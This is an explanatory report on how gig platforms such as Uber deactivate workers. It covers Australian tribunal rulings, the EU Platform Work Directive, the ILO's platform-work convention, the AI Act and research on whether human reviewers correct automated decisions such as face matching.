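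An employee called Khan the next day. Khan asked which delivery the complaint concerned, but the employee would give only the date and would not say whether the customer was a woman. Khan first guessed that the customer was a woman, then described an apparently drunk customer whom he called "he". The commissioner noted that the complainant's sex was relevant to this conversation, since Khan may well have been defending himself over the wrong delivery.

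Just after midnight on 20 July, Uber reopened Khan's account and sent him a formal warning. A warning is supposed to give the worker time to change, but thirteen hours later Uber suspended him again and sent the preliminary notice, which relied on the same two complaints. Uber deactivated him on 29 July. In January 2026 the Commission held that Uber had not complied with the Code and ordered it to reactivate him and restore his lost pay.

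In May 2025 the police asked Uber for information about a passenger's complaint against Anwar Al Hussein, a driver since 2016. The Fair Work Commission's *Anwar Kareem Al Hussein v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) reproduces Uber's call to the person who had booked the ride. That person had not been in the car but said the passenger had reported by text message that the driver kissed her. Twelve minutes after that call began, Uber rang Al Hussein and asked about "unwanted sexual contact" on a recent trip, without saying which one. He denied it.

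The preliminary notice gave him the date of the trip and mentioned one earlier report. He asked three times for the discussion offered in the notice. Uber replied that a team would contact him, but nobody did, and it deactivated him on 10 June. The Code required Uber to make a representative available within a reasonable time.

Uber argued that the Code did not apply because this was serious misconduct. The Commission held that Uber had not established the misconduct, applied the Code, found a breach and ordered reactivation with lost pay. The decision means that a platform cannot avoid the tribunal just by making the accusation more serious, though it does not by itself mean that the passenger's account was false. In Washington State, by contrast, Uber's agreement with the drivers' centre excludes accusations of assault from the appeal process.

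Sajid Warraich first saw the complaints against him during the tribunal case, *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (Fair Work Commission, 2025). There were five in three years, about rudeness, sexism and racism, and he denied them all. Uber's only witness had not handled the complaints or the deactivation, and does not appear to have spoken to the employees who had. She said that an unnamed employee had considered Warraich's response and that Uber had checked whether the complainants had a history of bad-faith reports, but she could not say who decided that no more inquiries were needed, or how. As it had in Amsterdam, Uber said there had been a human review without showing what it involved. The commissioner gave the witness's evidence little or no weight and believed Warraich, who gave the only first-hand account.

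### Cases that Uber won

Uber has also won cases. In one, two riders accused a driver of seeking payment outside the app, and the Commission found that Uber had complied with the Code, according to *Application by the Applicant* on Fair Work Mate, a website that summarises the Commission's decisions. In another, the Commission dismissed a claim from a driver who said that three complaints about his driving were biased (Fair Work Mate).

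To comply with the Code, a platform needs reasonable grounds for deactivation, not proof that a complaint was true. Such grounds are fairly easy to find. Under the Code, the reason counts as established when the complaint would justify deactivation if true and the worker's response does not provide "adequate information" to address it. A driver who honestly remembers nothing unusual about a trip can offer little beyond a denial, so the rule is fair only if the platform has told him enough to give a better answer.

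Uber's best-known win reached the Federal Court. Uber deactivated a driver named Anwar in September 2025 after four passengers complained that he was rude or aggressive. One complaint also alleged that he made suggestive remarks to two young women. Fair Work Mate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd*, which appears to describe the same case, reports that Uber had sent warnings and preliminary notices and considered his responses. The Commission dismissed his claim, and the Full Bench refused permission to appeal.

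In November 2026 the Federal Court dismissed Anwar's challenge, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026). The court considered whether the Full Bench had made a jurisdictional error, a legal mistake serious enough to invalidate its decision. It did not reconsider the complaints. Anwar objected that the hearing file left out documents Uber had been compelled to produce, but the court explained that such documents do not automatically become evidence. He had prepared his submissions with a large language model, and the court attributed his misconceptions to it. The court ordered him to pay costs because he had sued without reasonable cause.

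The ruling leaves *Ayyub* intact because the two cases raised different questions. But it shows that drivers normally have to present their evidence to the Commission, and that taking a case further can be expensive.

### Lost pay after a voluntary reactivation

A platform might try to avoid a ruling by reopening the account first. Mohammad Hotak, a driver in Adelaide, said three passengers assaulted him in March 2025 after he asked them to stop using drugs in his car. He called the emergency number and reported the attack at a police station. A passenger told Uber that Hotak had threatened them with a baseball bat, which he denied. Uber deactivated his account on 8 April.

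Uber reopened Hotak's account on 19 May, just before it had to respond to his claim. It accepted that it could not show the deactivation was fair, but argued that the Commission had nothing left to order. The Full Bench disagreed in September 2025, making a reactivation order and holding that Hotak should receive lost pay. *Uber ordered to pay lost wages in first-ever unfair deactivation case*, from the ACTU, Australia's national union federation, reports that the bench warned against "tactical reinstatement", which would let platforms avoid accountability.

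In an invented example, a platform wrongly deactivates 100 drivers who each earn A$1,200 a week. Ten of them apply to the Commission, and the platform restores their accounts after six weeks. On Uber's argument, the platform would owe these ten nothing. If the Commission orders full back pay, the platform owes them A$72,000. Such orders would give the platform a financial reason to check a case before deactivating anyone, although it would still pay nothing to the 90 who never applied.

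Tactical reinstatement was soon one of the issues again in the Fair Work Commission's *Tanzeel Ur Rehman v Portier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026), in which Uber Eats did not contest the fairness of the deactivation.

### How many claims, and how long they take

The Commission does not seem to publish totals of deactivation claims or their outcomes. Ittimani (2026), in *Deactivated Uber drivers allege reliance on automated system leads to unfair decision-making*, reported that "dozens" of drivers had brought claims, but the Commission's own file numbers suggest there were more:

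| Application | Date filed | File number for 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hotak, first application | 9 April | 38 |
| Hotak, second application | 24 April | 53 |
| Al Hussein | 25 June | 134 |
| Khan | 1 August | 185 |
| Rehman | 30 December | 384 |

These dates suggest that the Commission numbers applications in the order it receives them. If so, it received nearly 400 in 2025, and about nine a week from August. At least one worker applied twice, so the number of workers was lower. Uber has tens of thousands of drivers in Australia, according to Ittimani, but the share of deactivations that led to a claim can't be calculated without the total number of deactivations.

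Wins and losses in the published rulings, like the Washington figures, cannot show how many deactivations were wrong, because Uber may settle its weakest cases and the union may pick its strongest. The Commission also ordered DiDi, a rival ride-hailing platform, to reactivate a 66-year-old driver whom a passenger had accused of racism, because DiDi had not followed the Code (Fair Work Mate).

Parliament wanted the procedure to be quick and informal. The Commission's decision came 136 days after deactivation for Al Hussein and 167 days for Khan. Ayyub, who had to appeal, waited 276 days. Settlements are probably faster than these contested cases, but few drivers can go without their main income for that long.

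### Passenger safety and the right to know the accusation

In September 2026 Uber warned that the law was endangering passengers. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) describes the case behind the warning. Three passengers had complained within four months that a driver was speeding while using his phone. One said he had swerved while texting and using YouTube. Uber's records showed him driving at 93 km/h in a 60 zone, 89 in a 40 zone and 92 in an 80 zone.

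The driver denied it all and pointed to a clean record over 6,000 trips. Commissioner Stephen Crawford ordered Uber to reinstate him. The driver's evidence had held up under cross-examination, the passengers had not testified, and Crawford thought the raw driving data was inadequate to support the speeds Uber claimed. He also found that Uber had told the driver too little about the complaints for him to respond properly.

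Uber is appealing and wants the order suspended in the meantime. It says Crawford decided the case from written material without hearing live witnesses, although much depended on the driver's credibility, and that he disregarded the risk of revealing who had complained. The Commission had reportedly just reinstated another driver who faced 16 misconduct claims, including claims of causing a crash and making sexualised comments. Uber took its concerns to Victoria's transport safety regulator and called on the federal government to change the law.

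Part of this objection is sound. A passenger who had a frightening ride has little reason to testify against a driver who may know where she lives. If tribunals disbelieve complaints whenever the passenger does not testify, dangerous drivers will sometimes get their accounts back and put other passengers at risk. Three complaints from people who do not know each other are also much stronger evidence than one.

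But on a platform of this size, some innocent drivers will have such patterns of complaints too. Suppose, using invented figures, that a safe driver receives one false or mistaken complaint per 2,000 trips and makes 1,000 trips in four months. The driver would have about a 1.4% chance of three or more complaints in that time, so among 20,000 safe drivers, this would happen to nearly 290. A pattern of complaints is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a weaker reason to end somebody's work without checking further.

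How much a platform should disclose is harder to resolve. Under the Code, a platform need not reveal information about a person if it reasonably considers that doing so "may pose a risk" to that person's safety. Yet the platform's notices must contain enough for a reasonable worker to understand the accusation. For a courier, these aims can conflict, because a delivery time may be enough for him to identify the customer's address. If Uber had told Khan that the complaint concerned a delivery at 1 am, he could probably have worked out who had complained.

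However, withholding the details of a complaint protects the complainant less than it seems to, and it mainly hurts innocent drivers, as with the fraud accusations in Amsterdam. If Khan did ask the woman for her Snapchat, the date and the words "personal questions" were enough to tell him who had complained. The remaining danger is that an innocent driver will be angry enough to confront somebody over a false accusation. That risk may justify withholding the complainant's name, and sometimes the exact time, but hardly what the driver is supposed to have said.

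Michael Kaine, the TWU's national secretary, replied that Uber should invest in "proper human-led processes instead of algorithms" and that the company had contradicted itself on its data. The government does not appear to have responded publicly to Uber's call for changes. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2024) describes the Code's aim as balancing the needs of platforms and workers, and the Code lets platforms suspend someone immediately over a safety complaint. The dispute is therefore mainly about what a platform must show before it can remove a worker permanently.

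In the speeding case, Uber's best evidence was phone location data, which did not depend on the passengers' accounts. If a phone's recorded positions are 250 metres apart after ten seconds, the car was travelling at 90 km/h. If one position is wrong by 50 metres, the true speed could be 72 or 108 km/h. An expert could check the raw positions for such errors, and for whether the car was on the road with the lower limit. Uber could have given the Commission that data without naming anyone who had complained.

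## The new rules: the EU directive, the global labour convention and national laws

Couriers in Seattle and Australia can contest a lockout under rules written for platform work, and Europe is now getting such rules too. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires a person rather than software to decide on suspensions and deactivations. It entitles workers to written reasons and, if they challenge the decision, to an answer within two weeks. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, but only four of the 27 met the deadline. Unlike the rules in Seattle and Australia, the directive does not define a valid reason for removing a self-employed courier.

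### Systems that "take or support" decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions that software makes alone, which is why Uber kept citing its human reviewers. The directive's chapter on algorithmic management covers systems that "take or support" decisions with significant effects on workers. If an employee reads Danuta's fraud score before closing her account, the directive still applies to the score, and the platform must explain its software even if the human review is genuine.

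Under Article 9, a platform must tell workers which kinds of decision its systems take or support, which main factors they use and how much each one counts. It must also state its grounds for suspending or deactivating workers. Workers must get this information by their first working day, before any change that affects their working conditions, and whenever they ask. Danuta would learn roughly what the Amsterdam drivers got only by winning on appeal. But Article 9 does not expressly require exact thresholds, so she might know that her phone's location counts most without knowing how many mismatches trigger a flag.

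Workers can also take their ratings and other work data with them, and the platform must send the data straight to a third party if the worker asks. This could help a union calculate lost pay for people who can no longer open the app, a task that slowed the drivers' union in Washington State.

Article 7 bans platforms outright from using automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or to collect any data while she is neither working nor offering to work. Platforms also may not infer her health, ethnic origin or union membership, or predict whether she will exercise rights such as joining a union or taking collective action. Deliveroo's old booking scores in Italy would probably have fallen outside the ban on prediction, because the system lowered a worker's score after she went on strike, as it did after any other absence, and did not predict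 whether she would strike.

The directive also bans platforms from establishing a worker's identity by comparing biometric data with a database. Its recitals, the explanatory preamble, limit this ban to searches that compare one face with many. Platforms can still use selfie checks that compare a worker's face with the worker's own photo, where other law allows it.

However, in the same recitals the European Union rules out workers' consent as a basis for processing their data. Without consent, a platform would probably need a law that authorises selfie checks, and the Italian regulator banned Foodinho's checks because no law authorised them. Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding on their own, so courts may have to decide whether the checks can continue.

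### A person must make the decision

Under Article 10, any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any other decision that does equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being". According to the recitals, a restriction is any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. A score that moves a rider to the last booking time might therefore count as a restriction.

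A failed selfie that stops a courier from starting her shift might too. A platform could reply that it has decided nothing until the check is complete, and the directive does not settle the point. A person could make the decision by reviewing only the selfies the software rejects. In the earlier illustration, it rejected 1,445 of 100,000. At one minute each, reviewing those would take about three eight-hour shifts, compared with more than 200 for all 100,000.

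The platform must also employ enough people to oversee its systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. It may not dismiss or discipline them for doing so, which matters because an employee who could lose her job for reopening accounts cannot safely use that authority. These requirements expressly cover the staff who oversee and evaluate the systems, but Article 10 does not specify what the employee who approves a particular deactivation must read, or whether she must hear from the worker first. A platform might try to comply by having somebody click "approve". A court could well reject that, as the Amsterdam appeal court rejected Uber's undocumented reviews, but a worker or a regulator would first have to bring the case.

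At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual decisions affect workers, and workers' representatives must take part. If it finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, and if necessary change the system or stop using it. The evaluation could show how often face checks reject rightful account holders, and which account holders they reject. But Article 10 does not require any particular figures, and the platform does not have to publish the results, although it must give them to workers' representatives, and to workers and authorities who ask.

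### Danuta's lockout, day by day

Article 11 gives workers an explanation, a contact person, written reasons and a review. Suppose Danuta's country has adopted the directive word for word, and a customer again reports that his meal never came and that she threatened him.

| Day | What happens | What the directive requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday, day 0 | The platform suspends Danuta | A person decides, and she gets written reasons the same day |
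| Tuesday, day 2 | It deactivates her | A person decides again, and she gets written reasons the same day |
| Wednesday, day 3 | She asks what she is supposed to have done | A trained contact person with proper authority discusses the facts and reasons with her |
| Thursday, day 4 | She requests a review | The platform has two weeks to reply |
| Tuesday, day 16 | | Last day to correct the deactivation, if it infringed her rights |
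| Thursday, day 18 | | Last day for a precise, substantiated written reply |

The two deadlines run from different dates. The platform must reply within two weeks of Danuta's request, but must correct a wrongful decision within two weeks of making it. If it takes the full two weeks to reply, it will answer two days after the correction deadline. If she had waited three weeks to ask for a review, the correction deadline would already have passed. National laws could fix this by counting both periods from the worker's request.

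Danuta is better off than before because she gets reasons on the first day and can talk to somebody on the fourth. But she has no right to answer the accusation before the platform deactivates her, whereas Australian platforms must normally consider the worker's response first. Article 11 also does not expressly entitle her to the text of the complaint. If the first statement of reasons is vague, she may have to wait for the reply on day 18 to learn which delivery the customer meant. Assuming she earned €400 a week, she will have lost about €1,000 by then.

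If a platform cannot correct a wrongful decision, it must offer adequate compensation. Danuta could argue that this covers the pay she lost before her account reopened. The platform might reply that it has corrected the decision and owes nothing more. She could also rely on Article 18, which requires member states to provide impartial dispute resolution and redress, including compensation, when a platform infringes her rights under the directive.

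A more serious problem is that the duty to correct a decision applies only if it "infringes the rights" of the worker. The recitals give labour rights, non-discrimination and data protection as examples. Suppose an employee reads the file, believes the customer and sends Danuta clear reasons on time, but the customer was lying. Danuta has lost her work through a mistake, yet it is not obvious which of her rights the platform has infringed. She might argue that it holds inaccurate data about her or has broken its contract. In Seattle, the platform would have to show that the threat more likely than not happened.

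If a worker goes to court, the directive requires that judges be able to order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material, while protecting that material from wider disclosure. Organisations with a legitimate interest can bring or support cases, and the platform may not punish workers for complaining. National data protection authorities enforce the data-related parts of the chapter and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit.

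### Which rights depend on being an employee

Most of the chapter also applies to self-employed people, because the EU based those rules on its power to protect personal data. The main differences are:

| Protection | Employee | Self-employed |
|---|---|---|
| Information about systems and limits on data use | Yes | Yes |
| A person's decision on lockouts | Yes | Yes |
| Reasons, review and correction | Yes | Yes, except for "business users" |
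| Representatives take part in the regular evaluation | Yes | No such right, but workers can ask for the results |
| Consultation on new systems, and health and safety duties | Yes | No |
| A fair reason for dismissal | Depends on national employment law | No |

The last row is why employment status still matters so much. The directive presumes that a worker is an employee if facts indicate that the platform directs and controls her, and the platform must then prove otherwise. If it fails, Danuta can use national dismissal law, which the directive leaves in place. The presumption applies only to periods from 2 December 2026.

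The exception for business users could cover many workers. The term "business user" comes from Regulation 2019/1150, an EU law that protects businesses selling to consumers through online platforms. A self-employed cleaner who finds private clients through an app may well be a business user. She would then get that regulation's protections, which include reasons for a suspension and normally 30 days' notice of termination, but not the directive's two-week review. Uber's drivers may fall outside the exception, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that Uber provides a transport service rather than just an online intermediary service. Business users keep the right to have a person make the decision, because the exception applies only to Article 11.

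### Four countries on time

Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the directive's deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten more countries had finished consulting unions and employers or had published work plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already complied with parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus had laws giving platform workers an employment status.

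Some of the largest countries are far behind. France's labour minister said the country would be late, and Germany was one of eight countries that had not published a draft, as Simet and Bacciarelli reported the day before the deadline. Italy's place among the four is more encouraging, given the record of Deliveroo and Foodinho there, though meeting the deadline does not guarantee that its law is good.

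On deadline day the European Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). It can open infringement proceedings against those that don't. It first sends a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion, and can finally ask the Court of Justice to fine the country. Simet and Bacciarelli point out that the court fined Germany €34 million in 2025 for its delay over a whistle-blower directive whose deadline had passed more than three years earlier. Spain had to pay €6.8 million plus €19,700 a day over another directive. These sums are small for a national budget, so the threat of a fine may not make governments act much faster.

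Meanwhile, a courier in Paris or Berlin generally can't sue a platform for breaching the directive, because an unimplemented directive binds the state but not private companies. After the deadline, however, national judges must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, so a French judge might take it into account when deciding whether a platform ended a contract fairly. Under the Court of Justice's 1991 *Francovich* ruling, the courier may also be able to claim damages from the state if its delay in implementing the directive caused her loss. Both routes require a lawsuit. For now, the GDPR remains her most practical protection because it applies directly in every member state. Among other rights, it entitles her to a copy of her data.

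### What platforms, governments and unions object to

Platforms' main objections are about safety and cost. In Seattle and Australia, Uber argued that similar rules keep problematic or dangerous workers on the road. That argument is weaker against the directive, which lets a platform suspend somebody within minutes, without hearing from her first, as long as a person decides. Cost is a more serious concern for a small platform. Even if it gets only one urgent complaint a month, it needs somebody on call every night who can read the file and write to the courier in a language she understands. A company the size of Uber can spread that cost over many more cases.

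Some governments worry that platforms will avoid the rules by using subcontractors. The Bundesrat, which represents Germany's states, called on the federal government to present a draft law and suggested requiring platforms to employ food couriers directly. In *Employees without Employers*, Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) support such a ban on subcontracted labour. The directive requires only equal protection for people who work through an intermediary, with joint liability where appropriate. Without such rules, a subcontractor's courier who is locked out by the platform's software may find that the subcontractor has no access to the evidence and the platform denies being her employer.

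Unions fear that some governments will use the new law to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*). Governments may not use the directive as grounds for lowering the general level of protection for platform workers, but they can claim other reasons. In Greece, fourteen unions of delivery workers asked the labour ministry for stronger protections in October (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections as Greece prepares to adopt EU platform*). Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch object mainly to the delay. They argue that workers should not have to establish their rights "one lawsuit at a time", and that governments that delay lose taxes and social contributions. The Commission estimates that loss at up to €4 billion a year across the EU.

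### The global labour convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted the first global treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. Convention No. 193 passed by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026). The United States and New Zealand voted against it, and Britain abstained. India also abstained, according to Bot Populi. Human Rights Watch lists Australia among the supporters, but Bot Populi lists it among the abstainers.

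Article 15 of the convention covers decisions that an automated system generates. Workers who request it must get a written explanation, "without unreasonable delay", of significant decisions that harm their access to work. They must also have access to a review, "as appropriate", if a platform suspends or deactivates them or withholds money it owes them. Countries must ensure that platforms have "appropriate human involvement" in these procedures. Article 17 requires countries to take measures to prohibit deactivation on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds.

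De Stefano (2026) argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that a review under Article 15 must be a meaningful human review, because software checking its own decision would use the same data and logic again. De Stefano, a law professor, discloses that he assisted the workers' side in the negotiations. His conclusion is sensible, but the phrase "appropriate human involvement" is loose enough for a government to accept less, perhaps a person who supervises an automated appeals system. The record of the negotiations may not settle what the phrase requires, since the employers' and workers' spokespersons agreed this article in private.

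De Stefano also reads "unlawful" broadly, to include arbitrary deactivations that violate good faith. A courier could use that argument in a country whose contract law already requires good faith. Elsewhere, a platform could reply that no national law prohibits it from ending a contract without a reason.

The convention protects locked-out workers less than the directive does, because it sets no fixed deadline for a review and does not require a person to make the original decision. Human Rights Watch reports that employers' representatives and a few governments had pushed for less prescriptive rules. A non-binding recommendation was meant to add detailed guidance, but the negotiators ran out of time. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* notes that the convention binds only countries that ratify it. It may therefore matter most in countries with no rules on deactivation.

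### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act applies beyond platforms. Employers of all kinds now manage people with software. In an OECD survey of 6,047 managers, an average of 79% of those in the European countries surveyed worked for firms with at least one algorithmic management tool, according to Wolters Kluwer. The Platform Work Directive does not protect a warehouse worker whose shifts depend on such a tool.

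The AI Act classifies AI as high-risk if an employer uses it, for example, to decide on terminations, evaluate performance or allocate tasks based on people's behaviour. Developers must design such systems so that people can understand, override and stop them, and must help the people overseeing them guard against automation bias. Employers must assign oversight to staff with the competence, training and authority to do it, and must tell workers before using the system. Article 86 lets a person seriously harmed by a decision ask what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. But Wolters Kluwer points out that the act does not combine explanation, challenge and review for every worker.

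The act is also narrower than the directive in that it excludes software that only follows rules written by people. Uber said Manjang lost his account under a rule triggered by four suspicious logins plus one failed face check. That rule may be too simple to count as AI under the act, but it would still be an automated decision-making system under the directive.

The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In the Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposed postponing the duties for employment systems until December 2027 at the latest. The Council and Parliament provisionally agreed on the AI part of the package in May 2026. A worker who loses an account now therefore probably cannot rely on these duties.

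### India's state laws

The Indian state of Rajasthan passed the country's first law on platform workers in 2023. It provides for a register of workers, a welfare fund paid for by a levy on platforms, and a state complaints procedure, but it does not limit the reasons for deactivation. Karnataka's Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act of 2025 goes further by normally requiring platforms to give valid written reasons and 14 days' notice before they terminate a worker. For a courier like Danuta, two weeks' notice would help more than a two-week review, because she could keep earning while she challenged the decision. Both laws depend on a state welfare board and detailed rules, so what a worker can obtain in practice depends on how far each state has put them in place.

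## Do human reviewers correct the machine?

The GDPR, the Platform Work Directive and the ILO convention all rely on people to catch software's mistakes. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that people cannot do this reliably and that rules which assume they can may make matters worse. He writes about courts, police forces and welfare agencies, but notes that much of his analysis also applies outside government.

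### Green's argument

Green examined 41 laws, bills, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials may depart from the software's advice, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". His argument has five steps:

1. These policies assume that people can tell when software is wrong and correct it.
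2. Most research suggests that people can't do so reliably. Automation bias leads them to accept bad advice, and when they do overrule software, they often pick the wrong cases.
3. The usual remedies don't solve the problem. Reviewers in most high-stakes settings can already overrule the software, explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without eliminating it.
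4. Requiring human oversight therefore gives the public false confidence in flawed software.
5. It also shifts the blame for mistakes from the managers who chose the software to the employees who work with it.

As evidence of misplaced trust, Green cites London police officers who believed a live face recognition system was right three times as often as it was. American judges, by contrast, often overrule software that assesses defendants' risk, but typically to detain people it would have released. Green thinks reviewing software's predictions is inherently hard. Organisations adopt software because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to judge its predictions.

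Platforms shift blame the way he describes. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false face match, the police chief blamed sloppy detective work. Uber likewise cited human error in the cases of Manjang and Imran Raja.

Green would keep human review, but he proposes that an agency first justify in writing why software suits the decision and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could use the software only after public review and approval. If the software needs constant correction, he thinks the agency should improve it or stop using it.

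The argument is weakest where it concludes that rules requiring human reviewers are harmful because the reviewers are unreliable. An unreliable safeguard can still be better than none. Such a rule does harm only if lawmakers would otherwise have banned the software or demanded something better. With platforms, the alternative may well be software that nobody checks.

### Do professionals do better?

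Many experiments on automation bias test people who have little reason to try hard. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used crowdworkers from Amazon's online marketplace, for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own field, and three other studies with experts and realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias.

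Platform reviewers do this work every day, so they might do better than crowdworkers too. But crowdworkers rush because they earn more by finishing more tasks, and platform reviewers may be under similar pressure. Uber said its reviewers in India spend less than 25 seconds on a selfie.

The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* cites British child welfare experts who corrected wrong advice from an algorithm. It argues that the law should require companies to test whether oversight works. But in its contributors' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. The contributors and Green agree that oversight needs evidence that it works, but they disagree about whether the law should rely on reviewers before that evidence exists.

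Reviewers might also do better if they record their own decision before they see the software's. Green considers this promising, and psychologists have since tried it on a task very similar to checking selfies.

### Matching strangers' faces

It is hard to tell whether two photos show the same stranger, though most people easily recognise a friend in different photos. Even with good pictures, the average person gets 20% to 30% of pairs wrong, according to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025).

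Experience alone doesn't make reviewers better at matching faces. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked passport officers and students to find a face in a list of candidates that software had selected. The officers used the system daily but did no better than the students. Forensic face examiners and naturally gifted "super-recognisers" do reliably better. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* reports that some people barely beat chance while others are nearly perfect. A platform could therefore gain more by testing prospective reviewers for this ability than by counting their years in the job.

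Hua and colleagues tested 129 members of the US public. Each participant saw 78 pairs of faces, for two, five or ten seconds each, and decided whether each pair showed the same person. Participants then saw a simulated system's verdict and could change their answer. The researchers had told them that the system was right 92.3% of the time. Participants were right 65.3% of the time on their own and 78.9% of the time with the system's help, which was less than they would have scored by always following it.

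The system's mistakes still misled participants who decided before seeing its verdict. On the pairs it got wrong, their accuracy fell by 31% to 45% after they saw the verdict. They switched to the wrong answer in 33% of these cases when they had only guessed, and in 6.7% when they had felt certain.

Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, got better results from 86 people in Germany, using real software that was right 92.5% of the time. Participants judged some pairs without help and others with the verdict on the screen from the start. For a third set, they decided first and saw the verdict only if it contradicted them. The odds of a correct answer were about 1.9 times as high with an immediate verdict as without help, and about 2.2 times as high when the verdict appeared only after a disagreement. The results work out as follows for every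 1,000 pairs:

| | Software's mistakes left uncorrected | Correct verdicts overruled | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 75 | 0 | 75 |
| Person sees the verdict at once | 21 | 56 | 77 |
| Person decides first and sees the verdict only if they disagree | 28 | 40 | 68 |

People corrected most of the software's mistakes, but they also made many new ones. The difference between the two ways of showing the verdict was not statistically significant. Deciding before seeing the verdict also gives people no reason to look again when they have independently made the same mistake as the software, which happened in about a quarter of the cases the software got wrong.

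The two experiments differ partly because Hua and colleagues removed the pictures before showing the verdict, so participants could not look again, as a platform reviewer usually can. Kokje and colleagues, however, used clear, front-facing photos, which are easier to judge than a selfie taken under a street lamp.

People can still make mistakes when the software helping them is always right. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, asked 110 Londoners to judge whether pairs of faces showed the same person, and gave them the results of a system that was right about every pair. They told participants that the system had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests, but nobody got every answer right. Only 10% of the pairs showed two different people, and participants who saw just "match" or "mismatch" became more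 inclined to answer "match" than those who saw a similarity score. A reviewer who sees only rejected selfies might instead come to expect impostors, but the experiment did not test that.

### When a second look still helps

A reviewer who is less accurate than the software overall can still be useful if she sees only the cases where the software is least reliable. In the earlier example of 100,000 selfies, the software rejected 950 impostors and 495 rightful account holders. Suppose a reviewer judges 80% of each group correctly. She would clear 396 rightful holders but also let in 190 impostors. The platform has to decide whether restoring the rightful holders is worth admitting those impostors, and it could ask for another selfie before reopening the doubtful accounts.

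Human reviewers may be less than 80% accurate on this queue, because people also find poor pictures hard and, as Mueller and colleagues note, tend to err on the same faces as software.

Adding reviewers helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In that case, the majority of three people who are each right 80% of the time would be right about 90% of the time. But Mueller and colleagues found that different groups of people largely agreed on which faces looked alike, so reviewers will often misjudge the same pairs. In Manjang's case, at least two of Uber's three reviewers must have misjudged the same dark photo.

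Other information in the file can also influence a reviewer. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) asked 149 people to compare a criminal's face with three candidates. They attached high confidence scores or incriminating biographical details to candidates at random, and participants thought those candidates looked most like the criminal. A reviewer who sees Danuta's fraud flag next to her selfie may see less resemblance between the two faces than they would without the flag.

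### Overseers who knew the software was biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each made 12 choices between pairs of applicants for a job or loan. 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a program that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from one that favoured men and Germans. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

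The professionals were as likely to follow the biased program as the fair one. Those who decided alone somewhat favoured women. The fair program removed that preference, while the biased one led people to discriminate against women and against Italian applicants.

However, even when the software graded one applicant clearly higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore attribute the results to algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow software, rather than to automation bias. People can still adopt some of a program's biases even when they ignore most of its advice.

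In follow-up interviews, 13 participants discussed how they made such choices. They asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule software. They also put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, which is a concern for internal appeals because the reviewer works for the platform. The rest of the study is less like a deactivation, because the professionals had no accusation to investigate and could not ask the applicants anything.

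In an experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when each correction took extra effort. A platform may create the same problem if its reviewers can confirm a deactivation with one click but must write a justification to reverse it.

### Michigan's 40,000 fraud suspects

Michigan's unemployment agency made some fraud decisions by software alone and others with staff involved, which allows a rare comparison. From October 2013 to August 2015, the agency used a system called MiDAS to identify benefit fraud and assess penalties. It later reviewed about 50,000 cases involving some 40,000 people, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). People it wrongly accused had lost wages and tax refunds.

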